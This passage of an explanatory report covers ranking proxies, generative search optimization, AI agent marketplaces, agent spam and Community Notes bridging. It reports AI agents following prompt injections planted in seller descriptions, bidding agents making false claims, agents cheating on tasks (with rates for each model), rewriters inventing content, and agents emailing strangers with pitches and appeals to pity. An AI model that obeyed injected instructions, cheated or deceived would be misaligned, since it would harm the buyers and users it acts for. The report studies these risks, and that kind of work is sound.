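| Page | Quality | Closeness to profile before | Closeness to profile after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1st | 2nd |
| B | 3 | 2nd | 4th |
| C | 2 | 3rd | 1st |
| D | 1 | 4th | 3rd |

Average quality stays at 2.5, but ρ drops from 1 to 0. Looking like a winner, which used to identify the good pages perfectly, no longer helps identify them at all.

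### What 20 rounds of rewriting did

| Domain | Alignment, start → end | Change | Quality, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 → 0.063 | −0.047 | 3.51 → 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 → 0.062 | −0.067 | 2.27 → 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 → 0.004 | −0.018 | 3.02 → 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 → 0.095 | −0.107 | 2.91 → 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 → 0.060 | −0.104 | 2.20 → 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 → 0.039 | −0.065 | 3.03 → 3.03 |

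Alignment fell in all six domains, by 0.068 on average, but quality did not generally fall with it. Quality rose in retail, hardly changed in news and debate, and dropped by more than 0.1 only in books, where alignment fell least. The main effect was that the direction in which the ranking pushed documents became less informative about their quality.

That direction wasn't very informative to begin with, since the highest starting value was only about 0.2. The decline was also uneven. In news, alignment was 0.191 after 15 rounds, higher than at the start, so a simulation that stopped there would have shown an improvement. In retail, it was almost zero after five rounds and then partly recovered.

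Gao and colleagues ran a control with randomly chosen targets to check whether rewriting alone could explain the decline. Alignment changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debate and −0.036 in news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 in the main runs. Retail is the most convincing comparison because the control and the main run both started at about 0.1. In debate, the control started at 0.009, so it had almost no alignment to lose.

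A second control froze the documents while the ranking continued. The average similarity between documents necessarily stayed the same, because it depends only on the documents. This control can't explain the fall in alignment.

There was little content homogenization, even though the term is part of the name CHASE. Similarity between documents answering the same query changed by at most 0.014 in any domain.

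The simulation treats a high rank as a stand-in for visibility in an AI answer. To test this assumption, the researchers had the ranking model write answers with citations. A randomly chosen cited document outranked a randomly chosen uncited one about 85% of the time (an AUC of 0.853, where 0.5 would be chance). The figure ranged from 73% in retail to 93% in news. The same model did both the ranking and the writing, so the link could be weaker in a search engine that uses separate systems.

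Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked 3,472 of the rewrites and found invented content in 3.4% of them. That rate is low for a single edit, but a document that never wins is rewritten about six times in 20 rounds. At 3.4% per rewrite, nearly a fifth of such documents would end up with invented content.

### A fixed ranker and short-sighted creators

The ranking model in CHASE never changes, so the fall in alignment comes entirely from the changing documents and the targets the simulation infers from them. A real search company can retrain its ranker or penalize tricks it notices. Retraining might restore some of the lost alignment, but it might also produce a model that fits the rewritten pages well without favouring better ones, as can happen in performative prediction.

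The simulated creators respond to the latest winners without planning ahead or considering what their rivals will do. They also get clearer feedback than real page owners, who see only some of the queries and learn the results late. These limits would probably slow real owners down. But a rewriter that tested its drafts directly against the ranker could find tricks that none of the 25 features measures.

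The targets are probably noisy as well. A domain has 100 to 200 documents, so only about 10 to 20 of them win in a round, which is few for estimating 25 coefficients. When Gao and colleagues changed the share of documents that counted as winners, the old and new sets of selected features overlapped by about 40%, compared with 11% for random selection. The features therefore reflect a real signal, but the selection is unstable.

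### Whether models prefer machine-written text

A rewrite might help a page even without any targets if models favor machine-written prose. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI–AI bias* with 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had one description by a person and others by language models. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then chose between a human and a machine description of the same item, seeing each pair in both orders.

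The machine descriptions might just have been better, so the researchers also asked people to choose without knowing who had written each one. The table shows how often each group picked the machine version.

| Item | Writer | Chosen by people | Chosen by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
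| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap for products is too large to dismiss, but the human data come from 13 research assistants, six for each type of item. The models are also old, and newer ones may have a stronger or weaker preference.

Laurito and colleagues worry that sellers will have to pay for AI writing just to avoid losing out, which they call a "gate tax". Sellers might need to write for several models if each one favours its own prose. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this by reanalysing the same data. Models chose their own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from how appealing each writer was and how much each chooser liked machine text. The 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so a small preference remains possible. On this evidence, one machine-written description would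 appeal to all five models.

In the 27 runs where Żatuchin could check, the order of the two texts typically decided about 40% of the items. This can hide a preference for the machine version. If a model takes the first text 80% of the time regardless of which version it is, and otherwise picks the machine version nine times out of ten, it will pick the machine version only 58% of the time across both orders.

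Search engines can favor the same style of prose and still cite different pages. *From Prompt to Recommendation* reports extremely low overlap between the sources that four live AI engines cited for the same prompt. One likely reason is that the engines retrieve different pages before choosing which to cite.

Retrievers can favour machine text too, a tendency researchers call source bias. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that pair human passages with machine versions of the same content. The five retrievers trained mainly on examples of queries and relevant passages favoured machine text on every dataset, though the preference was not always statistically significant.

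The researchers then gave this training to three retrievers that hadn't had it. The retrievers favoured machine text in 16 of 42 combinations of retriever and dataset before the training, and in 38 afterwards. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) found the same reversal in the retriever Contriever. Before training, its top result on a set of scientific claims was the correct human-written passage for 27.7% of queries and the correct machine-written one for 22.7%. After training on MS MARCO, a widely used collection of search queries, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%.

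The retrievers' bias toward machine-written text is unintended. Huang and colleagues suggest that it arises because the relevant passages in the training data are more fluent and specific than the rest, and machine text shares these qualities. Their evidence for the role of fluency is thin. The correlation between a passage's retrieval score and how predictable its wording is was at most 0.033 in magnitude, which explains about 0.1% of the variation. Xion and Nejdl's test of predictability did little better than chance. Both studies support the broader claim that training causes the bias. Older methods that match words behave less consistently, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

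### When every competitor optimizes

Deliberate optimization may achieve less than its sellers promise. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025), whose documents CHASE reuses, tested common edits such as a more authoritative tone, added statistics and simpler language on more than 16,000 documents. It measured whether a model cited the edited page earlier. Only 3 of 54 combinations of method and domain gave a significant improvement with GPT-4o-mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

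The best method added a summary at the top of the page to guide the model. In retail, it moved pages up by 0.36 places on average. 26% of pages rose, 13% fell and the rest did not move. Simply listing a page first among the documents the model reads moved it up by 2.77 places.

These results don't necessarily contradict the 2024 study, which mainly measured how many words of the answer drew on a page. A page can get more words without getting an earlier citation. Puerto and colleagues also placed pages at the top of the list themselves, so they didn't test whether rewriting helps a page get there. Given the source bias in retrievers, a machine rewrite might help a page more during retrieval than it does with the model that writes the answer.

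With ten competing pages, even the methods that worked produced steadily smaller average gains as more owners used the same one, and the gain approached zero when all ten did. This is partly because ten pages can't all move up. As in the creator game, each owner still has a reason to optimize.

Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *LEMSS*, studied how such competition changes the text. In each of their simulated contests, four or five copies of a small language model, with different personas, rewrote documents for 30 rounds to rank higher for a query. The models had access only to earlier documents and their rankings, not to the ranking formula. The researchers compared the results with a seven-round contest between students.

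The models' documents increasingly resembled past winners, as the students' had, and some models copied outright. The study's preprint, *CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025), reports that in contests between five copies of Google's Gemma 2, only about half of the documents were still unique by the end. Telling another model, Llama 3.1, not to copy kept more documents distinct, but the winning documents tended to be slightly lower in quality and relevance.

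Mordo and colleagues conclude that models reduce diversity more than people do, but the difference they measured was small. After seven rounds, the students' contests averaged 3.8 unique documents out of four, and the models' contests averaged 3.75 or 3.6, depending on the prompt. All the players in a model contest also ran on the same model, which would make their writing similar even without competition. The models' winning documents got quality ratings of 2.3 to 2.7 out of 3, compared with about 2.1 for the students'.

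The difference from CHASE may arise because LEMSS rewriters read the winning texts and can copy them. CHASE rewriters instead get five numerical targets, which very different documents can meet.

### Manipulated answers in live products

Tests on real search tools show that planted content can reach users quickly. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, BBC reporter Thomas Germain claimed in an article on his own website to be a world-champion hot-dog eater, and the article influenced AI answers by the next day. In a broader test described in Southern (2026), *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week*, researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, but the researchers' posts on other topics mostly failed to reach the tools' answers.

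These tests may have worked so well because no honest pages about the invented concept or the reporter's hot-dog record competed with the false ones. Changing the answer to a question that thousands of pages already cover would be harder.

*Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that peptide makers spammed a Reddit forum for biohackers, people who experiment on their own bodies, to influence ChatGPT and Google. Google's spam policy now explicitly covers attempts to manipulate AI answers, though the company says the change only clarifies rules it already enforced.

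A milder tactic is to publish a "best of" list for a product category and put one's own product first. Peec AI's *Self-promotional listicles analysis* examined 232,000 citations of "best of" lists in software reviews on six AI platforms between December 2025 and February 2026. About 11% went to lists whose publisher ranked itself first. That share averaged 3.6% on ChatGPT and 10.3% on Google's AI Mode, and Peec AI found no sign that the platforms were correcting the problem over those 12 weeks.

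The marketing agency Seer Interactive found that ChatGPT's citations of lists fell by 30% from December to January. This is compatible with Peec AI's finding, because Seer Interactive counted citations of lists, while Peec AI measured what share of them went to self-promoters. The size of the drop also suggests that a live system can change substantially within a month, unlike the fixed ranker in CHASE. Both companies have an interest in the subject because they serve marketers who want to appear in AI answers. Peec AI also cautions that its figures apply only to software.

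An AI system can also cite a company's page without recommending the company. Ray, in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, checked 100 "best" queries about business products in Google's AI Overviews on three dates between April and June 2026. She argues that a company's self-promotional list can act as a vote for the rivals it names. Makosiewicz, in *Self-Promotional Content Works*, likewise notes that Google often cited such lists but says this had an important limitation. A company that measures success by its citations may therefore be optimizing a proxy that helps its competitors.

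## Many AI agents on one platform

An AI agent here is a language model that can act for its owner, for example by sending email, posting or buying things. A shared platform is a marketplace, network or search system where agents of many owners meet under one set of rules. When a company publishes a list that puts its own product first, people still decide what goes on the list, but on a shared platform software can make such decisions for every party.

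### How common agents are

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. Fortune reported that on 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. On 21 October, Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Some of those people may hardly use Muse.

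The detection company Pangram estimates that 41% of long-form posts on LinkedIn show signs of AI generation (Hutchinson, 2026, *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?*). The estimate excludes short posts. It also doesn't measure how many agents post on their own, since people may have pasted in drafts they requested from a chatbot.

AI agents still write more than they buy and sell. In July 2026, an interviewee told Osmonbekov (2026) that agents couldn't fully join the online economy until someone solved the problems of payment and liability. Dots can now pay, but only through their owners' accounts.

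### Which steps of the loop get faster

Four properties of agents could speed up the loop.

| Property | Step it speeds up | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap copies | Third, through selection | Argued |
| Fast trial and error | Third, through adaptation | Measured in simulations, argued for live sites |
| Shared underlying models | First and second, because one trick scores well with many buyers | Partly measured in simulations |
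| Owners who keep whatever earns | Third, through selection | Argued |

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that software is easy to duplicate, so developers can spread the cost of training a model over millions of instances. An owner whose agent makes money could run a thousand copies of it the same day, whereas a Facebook page operator who copies a rival's trick still has to do the work himself.

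In the Bidding Arena experiments, a small-scale test of trial and error, a single revision of a bidder's instructions raised both its wins and its false claims. 404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack* argues that people who post masses of AI-generated videos on live sites are trying variants until a ranking algorithm promotes one. One such video had 362 million views. If each idea has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, trying a thousand ideas instead of ten raises the chance of finding one that works from 1% to 63%.

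A scammer who tries many tricks gains more when the targets share a model. Suppose a scammer faces 100 AI buyers and any given trick fools a buyer 10% of the time. If the buyers respond independently, the best of 22 tricks will probably fool about 16 of them. If all 100 run on the same model and react identically, there is a 90% chance that at least one of the 22 tricks fools everyone. Real agents fall between these cases because their owners give them different instructions.

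Owners select among agents by keeping those that earn money and dropping those that don't. Hammond and colleagues say this kind of replacement could matter more in future, but this is still a prediction.

### Agents that email strangers for money

*There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) describes an email sent to the news site 404 Media in August 2026. The sender claimed to be Kudzu, an agent running on a laptop, and said its owner had told it to earn money. According to a linked blog post, Kudzu had tried six ways to earn money, cost its owner $147.17 in computing and earned nothing. The email and the blog post are the only evidence for this account, and a person could have written either.

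The emails from iLands, a platform on which people create agents that look for paid work, are better documented. In September 2026 its agents were emailing journalists, lawyers and academics. Ernie Smith, a freelance writer, got over a dozen pitches in three days, mostly offering to do his research for about $25, according to Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026). Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, lists offers to fact-check an article for $20 and to explain what an AI agent is. Some messages appealed to pity. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, quotes one from an agent called Yun, whose profile picture resembled a child, saying it had received no orders in 26 days.

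The founder, Kaixin Tang, explained the agents' finances in a post that Smith (2026) reproduced. Each agent has a budget of tokens, and 1,000 tokens pay for about $1 of computing. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spend about 230 a day on average, so an agent without income would run out after 13 to 43 days. It would then enter "Deep Rest", from which it can recover.

This budget looks like a system that selects agents for earning, but it had done little selecting by September, when 173 of more than 27,000 agents (about 0.6%) were in Deep Rest. Tang said iLands was covering much of the cost, and many agents may have been too new to use up their budgets. The emails also seem to have earned very little, so sales can't explain why there were so many emails.

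Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, received about 40 emails from iLands agents in a week, nearly all of which mentioned his research on AI consciousness. Tang told him that a review had found no evidence that the platform or a person had directed the agents to write. Tang has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because agents built on similar models may well choose the same few people when they look for someone to write to about AI minds. Even if each agent sent only one polite email, the recipient could still get dozens. iLands has since added an unsubscribe link and is reviewing limits on how often its agents can write.

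Running 100 variants of a pitch for ten days would cost about $230 at the average rate of spending, so one variant that brought in a few hundred dollars would pay for all the others.

### Agents and accounts on other sites

Administrators of Mastodon, a social network made up of independently run servers, dealt with a wave of bulk sign-ups the same month. *“Boom Protocol” Spam* (2026), a notice from the moderator-support organization IFTAS, reports that the attack changed several times in a few days and quickly overcame each countermeasure. One administrator's new rule blocked 59 attempts in about eight hours. IFTAS asked people not to share details widely because the attacker might be watching. The attack adapted to filters, but the notice doesn't attribute it to AI agents, and a person with a script could have done the same.

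Kyle Kingsbury, who moderates a Mastodon server, attributes spam to language models. *The Future of Forums is Lies, I Guess* quotes his description of sign-up applications that moderators can't reliably reject without also turning away real people. Moderators have to use the appearance of sincerity as a proxy, so spammers only need their applications to look sincere.

In *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*, Lacsina describes researchers' findings that agents in their thousands had been using a little-known German wiki as a message board. By December 2026, eBay and other online businesses were writing policies to block agents, and some users were finding ways around the blocks, according to Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants* (2026). Blocking could select for agents that a site fails to recognize, because those are the ones that remain.

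### What buyer agents reward

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft to see what agents reward when they do the choosing. Buyer agents represented customers, and seller agents represented restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Buyer agents could search for businesses, message them, receive offers and pay.

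Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase was worth nothing. If a meal costs $20 on average, a customer who pays $18 for one gains $22 if it meets every requirement and loses $18 if it doesn't.

When the search tool supplied the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. With ordinary search, the leading models still did better than someone who picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes but couldn't ask about the extras.

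When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but didn't do better as a result.

The strongest bias was towards whichever business made the first offer. Buyers took the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, and in many cases they almost never took the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, but it was smaller in some cases. When hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, an advantage of 4.5 times.

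The habit of taking the first offer harms a customer only when a better one would have arrived later. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this habit partly explains why longer lists of businesses led to worse purchases.

### How a preference for speed could spread

The sellers in this market neither learned nor copied one another, so the experiment measured only the first two steps of the loop. A simple calculation can show what the third step might add.

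Suppose three sellers, picked at random, answer each request, and a share *p* of all sellers answer instantly with a careless offer. Buyers behave like GPT-4.1 with contractors, and the remaining 26.7% of purchases go to the second offer. A single fast seller among the three wins 60% of the time, two together win 86.7%, and three always win. If sellers then copy one another in proportion to sales, the next round's share is

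*p*′ = 1.8*p*(1 − *p*)² + 2.6*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

The share of fast, careless sellers rises from 10% to 17%, 28%, 43%, 60% and then 77% after five rounds. These figures use the mildest bias the researchers report for a model. Once everyone answers instantly, speed no longer helps anybody, but a seller who takes time to prepare a better offer comes third and gets only 13.3% of the sales.

### Manipulation by model

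Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat in their descriptions. Some used ordinary persuasion, such as invented awards and reviews, or warnings about food poisoning at other restaurants. Others used prompt injection, inserting text that looks like an instruction to the model, such as one to always choose this restaurant.

| Buyer's model | Ordinary persuasion | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
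| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the strongest version |
| GPT-4o | Raised payments to the cheats | Often sent them every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Clearly raised payments to the cheats | Often sent them every payment |

A seller using the same trick can therefore win the whole market or almost none of it, depending on which model the buyers use. This supports the concern about shared models, although each market in the experiment ran on one model by design. If buyers used different models, that would limit how much of the market a seller could win with any one trick.

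These models are from 2025, and later ones may resist manipulation better. But a model can have one of the two weaknesses without the other. Sonnet 4.5 resisted every manipulation but, in some conditions, always accepted the first offer, so a seller could exploit it without lying.

### How readily agents follow the crowd

Buyers or readers who copy what others choose give an early advantage to anything that already looks popular. Mingmin Feng, Eric Hitz and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Corvinus University of Budapest compared five language models with people on this tendency to copy others' choices. The study appeared in *npj Complexity* in November 2026, and Век's *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026), a Russian news report, describes it.

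The researchers gave the models the same choices that people had faced in two earlier experiments. In one, 277 participants had judged energy policies, and in the other, 284 had decided whether to switch to a new messaging app. Participants learned how many others supported a policy or how many of their contacts already used the app. The models generally needed fewer examples of other people's choices than the participants did before they followed them.

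The researchers put these tendencies into a simulation of 18 real friendship networks among American teenagers and ran it 155,520 times with different settings. The final number of adopters rose with the share of agents, and even a fairly small share produced more adoption than a network of people alone.

A hypothetical group of ten shows how a few agents can matter so much. Each member adopts an app once a certain number of others have, and those numbers are 0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first three members adopt, and then adoption stops because everyone else is waiting for at least four. If an agent that needs only three replaces one of the members who need four, it becomes the fourth adopter. That meets the next member's threshold, and the rest follow one by one until all ten have adopted.

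Real networks are rarely so finely balanced. The study also put no agents into a live community, and its models answered structured questions instead of reading a feed. PsyPost reports a similar result from a separate study of groups made up entirely of agents, which tended to conform to the majority. If agents on real platforms behave like this, an exploiting system that can fake some early support would gain more from doing so when agents make up much of the audience.

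### Moltbook

The largest public gathering of agents so far is Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site that opened in late January 2026. Meta bought it in March. Agents post, comment and vote, and the votes add up to a score called karma. If karma worked as a selecting system, the styles that earned it should become more common over time.

*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) repeats the site's own count of more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. Even if every post came from a different agent, well over a million agents never posted. Far fewer agents were therefore competing for karma than were registered.

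It is also unclear how much the agents decided for themselves. Agents on Moltbook post through a programming interface, and their owners can tell them what to post, although *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats the platform as having no human users in the loop. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz, "Hacking Moltbook: The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control", about a database that exposed millions of access keys. Anyone with an agent's key could presumably have posted in its name.

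*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) lists the agents that most often link otherwise separate parts of the network. One described itself as "speedrunning Moltbook karma", another as the King of Moltbook, and a third helped agents launch their own cryptocurrency tokens. Some participants were clearly pursuing karma or money. But the agents could just as well have been describing what their owners asked them to do, in which case the behaviour came from prompting and karma only measured it.

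*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether posting on Moltbook is social or an "as-if performance", and *Let There Be Claws* (2026) warns that the site's novelty and speed raise doubts about validity. To find evidence of selection, researchers would have to follow agents over time and see whether owners copied the high scorers and abandoned the rest, because a description of who is popular at one moment can't show this.

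*Harm in AI-Driven Societies* follows behaviour over time on Chirper.ai, another network of agents, and examines how exposure to toxic posts shapes the comments that agents write. Any such effect of exposure would be adaptation rather than selection.

### What tests of single agents miss

Hammond and colleagues list selection pressure as one of seven risk factors that arise when many agents interact. They compare training a single model to the development of a single organism, and the choices of developers, customers and regulators to natural selection, because those choices determine which models people use, copy or ban. Competition might favour deception or aggression, especially if owners judge agents relative to one another, so that one agent's loss is another's gain.

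Developers mostly test their systems in isolation, and these tests can't detect a change in the mix of agents. Results from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, help show why. The tracker measures how often agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
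| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Selection needs variation, and these models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan didn't measure whether cheating earns more, so what follows is an inference. Suppose an agent earns $1 for an honest run and $1.20 for one in which it cheats. If 90% of owners start with Astra and 10% with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and they switch in proportion to earnings, half will be using Gemini 3.8 Flash after about 19 rounds. The average rate of cheating will have risen from 7% to about 32%, but testing either model again would give the same result as before.

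If cheating cost the agent 20 cents instead, the same process would make cheating less common. Owners also choose models for price and ability. Astra is OpenAI's flagship, so owners who only want a capable agent may end up with an honest one.

Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which each population was made up of copies of one model. The copies played a game in which cooperating helps the group but leaves the individual worse off, and successful strategies passed to the next generation. Claude populations kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. GPT-4 populations started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini populations were unstable and often below 60%. A developer who tested only the first generation would have missed GPT-4's decline. The Claude result is good evidence that selection doesn't always make agents less cooperative.

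### Why agents might weaken the loop

Selection can favour a trick only if it works on buyers, and the Microsoft experiment suggests that some models are already hard to manipulate. A developer who finds a weakness in a shared model can also correct it for every buyer that uses the model with one update, whereas people have to learn about each scam separately.

Agents might also shop more carefully than people do. A person looking for dinner won't write to 100 restaurants, but an agent easily can, and sellers who expect questions about every claim have less to gain from vague advertising. The agents in *Magentic Marketplace* could have shopped this carefully but mostly didn't. Their haste may be easier to correct than a person's lack of time, since a marketplace could hold back all offers until a deadline.

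Honest sellers could also do better if buyers remember who cheated them. Agents can keep complete records and share them instantly, which would make a good reputation more valuable than it is among strangers. In the simulated marketplace of Yang and colleagues, losing sales helped to make models more honest, which offers some support for this. But reputation works only if sellers keep the same identity, because an owner loses very little if they can replace an agent that has a bad reputation with a fresh copy.

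A few well-designed agents might improve how people treat one another. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) models agents placed at random in a social network where people gain individually by not cooperating, and finds that an intermediate share of agents promotes cooperation best. In that model, someone chooses the agents to serve the common good, but on a commercial platform each owner chooses their own.

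## Ways to weaken the loop

A platform can intervene at each of the loop's four steps. It can score something closer to what people want, change how high scores turn into reach or money, make it harder for an exploiting behaviour to multiply, or test how participants will respond to a new rule before releasing it.

### Surveys and quality signals

The simplest way to improve the proxy is to ask people. Platforms show users short surveys about single posts and train a model to predict the answers for posts that nobody has rated. Jonathan Stray of UC Berkeley, interviewed in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), says predicting survey answers takes the same technology as predicting clicks. Platforms also use quality signals. YouTube, for example, predicts whether people would call a video sensational or authoritative.

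The best evidence for quality signals comes from a 2019 test in which Facebook removed them from some feeds. People ended up using the platform less.

Creators can also learn to imitate quality, as the AI rewriters did with the features of winning pages. Shiffman's *Feed Ranking and Social Harms* presents Google's published quality criteria as a model for social networks. Its evidence that the criteria work is weak, because it compares misinformation in conspiracy-related searches on Bing (2%) with Mark Zuckerberg's estimate for Facebook as a whole (about 1%).

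### Bridging-based ranking

Bridging-based ranking rewards content that people on opposing sides approve of. Ovadya and Thorburn call the simplest signal of this kind "diverse approval".

X uses a version of it in Community Notes, where volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. Its model predicts the rating that rater *u* gives note *n* as

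μ + *i*<sub>*u*</sub> + *i*<sub>*n*</sub> + *f*<sub>*u*</sub>*f*<sub>*n*</sub>.

Here μ + *i*<sub>*u*</sub> is how generously the rater usually rates, and *f*<sub>*u*</sub>*f*<sub>*n*</sub> is the approval that depends on which side the rater and the note are on. The remaining term, *i*<sub>*n*</sub>, is the note's appeal across sides. X publishes a note only if *i*<sub>*n*</sub> is at least 0.40 and the note passes some other tests.

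Suppose 80 raters belong to side A (*f*<sub>*u*</sub> = 1) and 20 to side B (*f*<sub>*u*</sub> = −1), and their usual rating is 0.2.

| Note | Approval on side A | Approval on side B | Total approvals | *f*<sub>*n*</sub> | *i*<sub>*n*</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jibe at side B | 95% | 5% | 77 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Plain correction | 70% | 70% | 70 | 0 | 0.50 |

The jibe wins a simple vote because side A is larger, but only the correction passes the bridging test. More raters from side A would give the jibe more votes but would not raise its *i*<sub>*n*</sub>.

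The table leaves out X's safeguard against small samples. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) shows that with *k* ratings, X in effect multiplies *i*<sub>*n*</sub> by *k*/(*k* + 8.97). The plain correction would therefore need 36 ratings before X published it.

### What Community Notes has achieved

X replaced majority voting with bridging in February 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 4,367 contributors before and after the change. A measure of how cleanly they split into two opposing camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65. It also fell among contributors who were active in both periods, so newcomers can't fully explain the drop.

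However, the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. Ten independent evaluators rated a sample of the later notes higher than earlier ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study had no comparison group, so other changes on the platform may have contributed to these results.

Waiting for agreement makes the system slow. According to Laprevotte, X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Studies he cites found that notes reduced reshares by 45% to 62%, but that they usually appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened. A note that halves the remaining 20% of engagement prevents only a tenth of the post's total. Bertani and colleagues report that only about 13% of posts with a proposed note ever display one. If those posts spread as widely as the others, notes would prevent little more than 1% of engagement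 across all posts with a proposed note.

This could help explain two conflicting findings cited in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025). One study found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61%, but a later analysis by the same researchers found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once it has stronger support and weaker opposition than several notes that X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule published 35,945 more notes than X's existing method. But notes that both methods published appeared only 0.9 hours earlier at the median under the proposed rule.

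Notes are even less suited to page farms. Mündges (2026) explains in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that each copy of a post on Meta's platforms needs its own note, whereas fact-checkers' labels spread to copies automatically. Meta has published about 50,000 notes in the United States in a year and a half, compared with more than 49 million fact-checking labels in the EU in 2025 alone. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

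### Attacks on bridging

Bridging removes the advantage of content that pleases only one side, but a false story that appeals to both sides could still do well. The formula also detects only one line of division. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that the number of dimensions in the model determines how many kinds of disagreement it can detect. In a country divided by both party and region, a post could win over both parties while insulting one region.

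Raters can also coordinate. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could keep helpful notes from appearing, and research showing that accounts can fake agreement across parties. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) attributes this vulnerability partly to the failure of a filter meant to remove bad raters. It suggests watching for a sharp fall in the number of notes published from one group, though the system often misjudges which side a note is on.

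AI systems can now also write notes, although people still rate them. Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to figures that Mündges cites. If developers train these systems on raters' approval, the systems could learn to invent supporting details, as the models trained to win over simulated audiences did.

### Bridging in the main feed

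X began a pilot in June 2025 in which selected contributors rated ordinary posts. Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025) reports that the company planned to use the ratings to build an algorithm that finds posts liked by people with different perspectives. The pilot labelled such posts but did not rerank the feed. Cooper and Arnao of the Knight-Georgetown Institute write that platforms have so far used this approach, called bridging, only for notes.

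The best test in main feeds is the browser-extension experiment in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Together, its five alternative rankings narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, enough to reverse about two and a half years of growth in American polarization.

The ranking closest to diverse approval replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. By itself, it had no significant effect on polarization, and it reduced the time people spent on X. A ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones did have a significant effect on polarization, as did one that added news from credible sources.

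As in the chronological-feed experiment of 2020, creators had no reason to adapt. The researchers expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect because creators would then write more constructively. That seems plausible, but page operators would also look for posts that the language model misclassifies as constructive.

### Cutting pay and reach

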